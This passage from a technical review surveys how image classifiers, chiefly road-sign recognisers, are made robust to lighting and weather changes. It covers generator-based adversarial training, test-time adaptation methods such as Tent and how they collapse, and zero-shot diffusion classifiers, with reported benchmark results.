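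A learned set also makes it possible to certify labels against changes that have no formula. Wong and Kolter used randomised smoothing, but added the noise to z instead of the pixels. For lighting, they certified 12.4% of pixels as correct for every change up to ε = 7.35. The guarantee covers only what the decoder can produce, so it does not apply to a real shadow outside the learned set. A small radius may also leave out whole kinds of damage. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 5 included defocus blur and JPEG compression but excluded snow, frost and fog.

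### Learning from unpaired pictures of road signs

Matched pairs of photographs are hard to collect on a road, because someone would have to photograph the same sign from the same position in sunshine and in snow. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) needed only two separate, unlabelled collections to learn how images vary, such as dark pictures of some signs and bright pictures of others.

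They used an existing image-translation method called MUNIT. It separates each picture into content, which should include the sign's identity, and style, which should include the lighting. To brighten a dark picture, the generator G combines its content with a random style for bright pictures. During training, another network tries to tell the results from real bright pictures, which pushes the generator towards realistic ones. Robey and colleagues then train the classifier's weights w to achieve

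min_w E[ max_{δ∈Δ} L(f_w(G(x, δ)), y) ]

where δ is the style, a list of two to eight numbers between −1 and 1. If G(x, δ) were simply x + δ, with a limit on the size of δ, this would be ordinary adversarial training.

Robey and colleagues tried three ways of choosing δ. The first draws a random style for each picture in a small batch, repeats this ten times, and keeps the round with the highest total loss. The second follows the gradient towards a higher loss. The third trains on three random styles per picture without searching for the worst case.

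The German signs in the next table vary naturally in brightness and contrast, unlike the artificial weather in CURE-TSR. For the brightness test, the researchers trained a small network on labelled signs with an average pixel value below 40 out of 255, then tested it on signs with an average above 170.

| Signs and change | Ordinary training | Worst of ten draws | Gradient search | Three random draws |
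|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, dark to bright | 40.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% | 48.3% |
| German, low to high contrast | 44.5% | 68.4% | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| CURE-TSR, clear to snow | 52.0% | 74.0% | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| CURE-TSR, clear to haze | 57.2% | 72.5% | 74.6% | 70.0% |
| CURE-TSR, clear to rain | 62.6% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 73.7% |

Every version beat ordinary training, but the best one depended on the condition. Gradient search was 14 points better than ten random draws for brightness and 13 points worse for contrast. A developer without labelled pictures of the new conditions could not tell in advance which to use. The generator had also learned from unlabelled pictures of the new conditions, which the ordinary network never received. This extra data alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because ADDA, an older adaptation method that used the same unlabelled pictures, reached only 27.6% for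 brightness and 14.7% for contrast.

The generator also helped in conditions harsher than those it had learned from. In another test, the generator learned from clear signs and signs in light haze, while the classifier's only labelled images were of clear signs. This classifier was 70.1% accurate in the heaviest haze, compared with 47.5% for an ordinary classifier trained on labelled signs in light haze.

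A generator can also help with signs from another country. One that had learned to darken German signs raised accuracy on dark signs in CURE-TSR, which uses images from Belgian streets, from 47.6% to as much as 73.0%. One that had learned to brighten general photographs helped much less with bright CURE-TSR signs, raising accuracy from 41.5% to 47.5% at best.

The largest test covered 50 ImageNet classes with five kinds of artificial damage. Training on random styles raised accuracy by 9 to 26 points, for example from 26.9% to 53.0% for brightness. The comparison with AugMix is less convincing because something may have gone wrong in AugMix's training. It scored about 1% or less on three kinds of damage, below the 2% expected from guessing among 50 classes.

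### One answer for every light, or an estimate of the light

The goal of these training methods is a single classifier f such that f(G(x, δ)) = y for every δ in Δ. Manipulation inference instead estimates the variable's value for the given image, then picks the class that best explains the image at that value. Which approach should work better depends on what distinguishes the classes.

In the two-pixel example used to explain deep CAMA, the classes differ in the ratio between the two pixels' values, which dimming doesn't change. A network trained on dimmed pictures can therefore learn to classify by the ratio alone, without estimating the brightness. Deep CAMA does estimate the brightness, and can choose the wrong class if its estimate is wrong.

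Suppose two signs differ only in lightness, with pixel values of 0.8 and 0.4, and the camera either keeps these values or halves them. All four combinations are equally common. A value of 0.8 can come only from the light sign and 0.2 only from the dark one, but 0.4 can come from either. A classifier that receives only the pixel value has to guess on half the pictures, so its accuracy is at most 75%.

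Estimating the exposure from the same pixel does not help, because 0.4 fits both exposures equally well. But if the camera's record of its settings gives the right exposure with probability q, accuracy becomes 50% + 50% × q, or 95% at q = 0.9. Training for a single answer should therefore work better when the classes differ in something the change does not affect. If they don't, estimating the change should work better, provided the system has other evidence about the exposure. The advantage comes from that evidence rather than from the generative model, since an ordinary network could also take the camera settings as an input.

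### Adjusting the network to current conditions

Training in advance works best when the developer can foresee the change or collect examples of something similar. Test-time adaptation uses the unlabelled images that the classifier receives after deployment. Deep CAMA's fine-tuning does this too, but most other test-time methods have no separate variable for the manipulation.

The simplest methods change the normalisation layers found in many networks. For each feature x, such a layer computes

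x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training images, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. Adaptation replaces μ and σ with their values in the current batch of images. If dim light multiplies a feature by k throughout the batch, it also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by k, and

(kx − kμ)/(kσ) = (x − μ)/σ

so the dimming has no effect on the layer's output. Real dim pictures also contain more noise, which doesn't cancel.

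*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) also adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. After each batch, it changes them to lower the entropy of the predictions, because confident predictions are more often right. On ImageNet-C, the error rate was 49.9% with updated statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent. On the most severely damaged CIFAR-10 images, the error rate was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with updated statistics and 14.3% with Tent.

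These results did not carry over to real changes of light. Baek and colleagues tested Tent and two ways of updating the statistics with ResNet-18 on their automatic-exposure photographs. On photographs of the television screen, all three methods lowered accuracy, from 39.2% to between 30.7% and 34.2%. On photographs of prints, they raised it from 13.1% to between 15.8% and 20.0%. Choosing a better exposure with Lens worked far better in both tests. Adaptation may have lowered accuracy on the screen photographs because pictures in the same batch differed too much for one set of statistics to suit them all.

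### Why adaptation can collapse

Entropy is zero whenever the network gives one label all the probability, even if that label is wrong, so a network can minimise entropy by labelling every sign "stop" with full confidence. Tent makes this less likely by adjusting a few numbers shared by a whole batch, but the risk remains when the starting predictions are poor. When Wang and colleagues adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

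Tent has difficulty with quick changes in lighting, such as when a car enters a tunnel. Suppose half the pictures in a batch come from daylight, where a feature averages 1.0, and half from the tunnel, where it averages 0.1. The batch mean is 0.55, so the feature seems unusually high in most of the daylight pictures and unusually low in most of the tunnel ones. Tent then makes the network more confident in whatever labels result. By default, each adjustment of γ and β takes effect only in the next batch, when the light may have changed again.

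*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) identifies three conditions in which adaptation can fail or do harm: a mixture of changes, small batches, and a run of images in which some labels are much more common than others. A car could easily meet all three. For example, a motorway may have many speed limit signs and no stop signs. During a collapse, the gradients often grew suddenly and then shrank. The proposed remedy, SAR, ignores some images with large gradients and looks for parameter values that can change slightly with little effect on the loss.

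*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) traces the failure to the network's internal features, where images of different classes normally form separate clusters. Lowering the entropy can merge these clusters until the network predicts only one class. The paper's correction balances how much each predicted class contributes to the adjustment, and it prevented collapse in tests on medical and ordinary photographs. However, its estimate of the class balance may become less accurate when some labels are much more common than others, which is also one of the conditions that cause trouble for entropy minimization.

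*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports that Tent and two other methods ran for 256 batches of damaged CIFAR-10 pictures without a reset, and none of them collapsed. They might still collapse in a longer or less orderly run. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes two existing safeguards, RDumb and PeTTA. RDumb returns the network to its original state at fixed intervals, and PeTTA checks whether features have drifted too far from those of the training images.

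Adapting to each image separately avoids mixing conditions, but a single image provides very little information. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025) tested this approach on ImageNet-C, carrying no information from one image to the next. The paper's own method had the highest average accuracy, 57.8%, compared with 55.0% for the unadapted network. A car entering a stretch of road with different lighting may therefore gain little from adaptation until it has captured more images.

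### Classifying with an image generator

Deep CAMA's tests on photographs used only two classes. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have since made generative classification possible with a thousand classes.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turn such a generator into a classifier without further training. They add random noise ε to the picture x, giving

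x_t = √a_t x + √(1 − a_t) ε

where a_t is close to one for light noise and close to zero for heavy noise. The generator then receives x_t and a candidate label c, and predicts the noise. The classifier repeats this for many noise samples and returns the label with the smallest average error:

ŷ = the label c with the lowest average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖²

Here ε_θ is the generator's prediction of the noise. If a noisy picture shows a stop sign, the label "stop" should make that prediction more accurate. The average error is used in place of the ELBO, which deep CAMA also uses to compare labels. Errors vary greatly between noise samples, so Li and colleagues test every label with the same samples and compare the differences in error.

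They applied the method to DiT, a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, and compared it with ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set for the same classes, ImageNet-A contains pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and ObjectNet is another set of object photographs.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 65.5% | 4.7% | 39.1% |
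| ViT-B/16 | 81.2% | 69.6% | 20.8% | 39.9% |
| Diffusion classifier | 79.1% | 66.7% | 30.2% | 33.9% |

The diffusion classifier is much more accurate on ImageNet than earlier generative classifiers, but the evidence of greater robustness comes almost entirely from ImageNet-A. That set contains images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and Li and colleagues suggest that the result may partly reflect this selection, since a generative classifier may share fewer of the ResNet-50's errors.

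Later results are also mixed. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that a diffusion classifier based on DiT was less robust than an ordinary supervised classifier to increasing snow and to images gradually turning into cartoons. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) found that the same type of diffusion classifier beat all but one of the ordinary classifiers on sketches.

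Computing time is a serious obstacle. DiT made 250 noise predictions for each of 1,000 labels, or 250,000 per picture. With Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, Li and colleagues dropped unlikely labels early, but an ImageNet picture still took about 1,000 seconds on one graphics processor. When a fast ordinary classifier first shortlisted 20 labels, the time fell to 150 seconds and accuracy rose slightly, from 61.4% to 62.6%. The method still took 18 seconds to classify a picture among 37 breeds of cat and dog, which is closer to the number of labels in a road-sign task. A car at 50 km/h travels 250 metres in that time.

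Other generators need much less computation. The 2025 paper on VAR uses one that predicts a picture in successive parts instead of removing noise. On 100 ImageNet classes, its accuracy was within one percentage point of the DiT classifier's, with 89 times less computation. However, it had no noticeable advantage over ordinary classifiers on several of the shifted test sets.

None of these classifiers has a variable like M to represent what happened to the picture. The noise they add is random and only helps to compare labels. A text prompt might be able to represent what happened instead. Li and colleagues had Stable Diffusion reconstruct pictures of pets, and the results were closest to the originals when the prompt named the animal and described the scene. Comparing "a stop sign at night" with "a yield sign at night" might work better on a dark picture than comparing the names alone, but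 Li and colleagues did not test prompts that describe the lighting.

A non-exhaustive search for direct successors to deep CAMA found only the paper by Zhang and colleagues. Neither that paper nor the studies of diffusion classifiers described above tested stickers or camera exposure.
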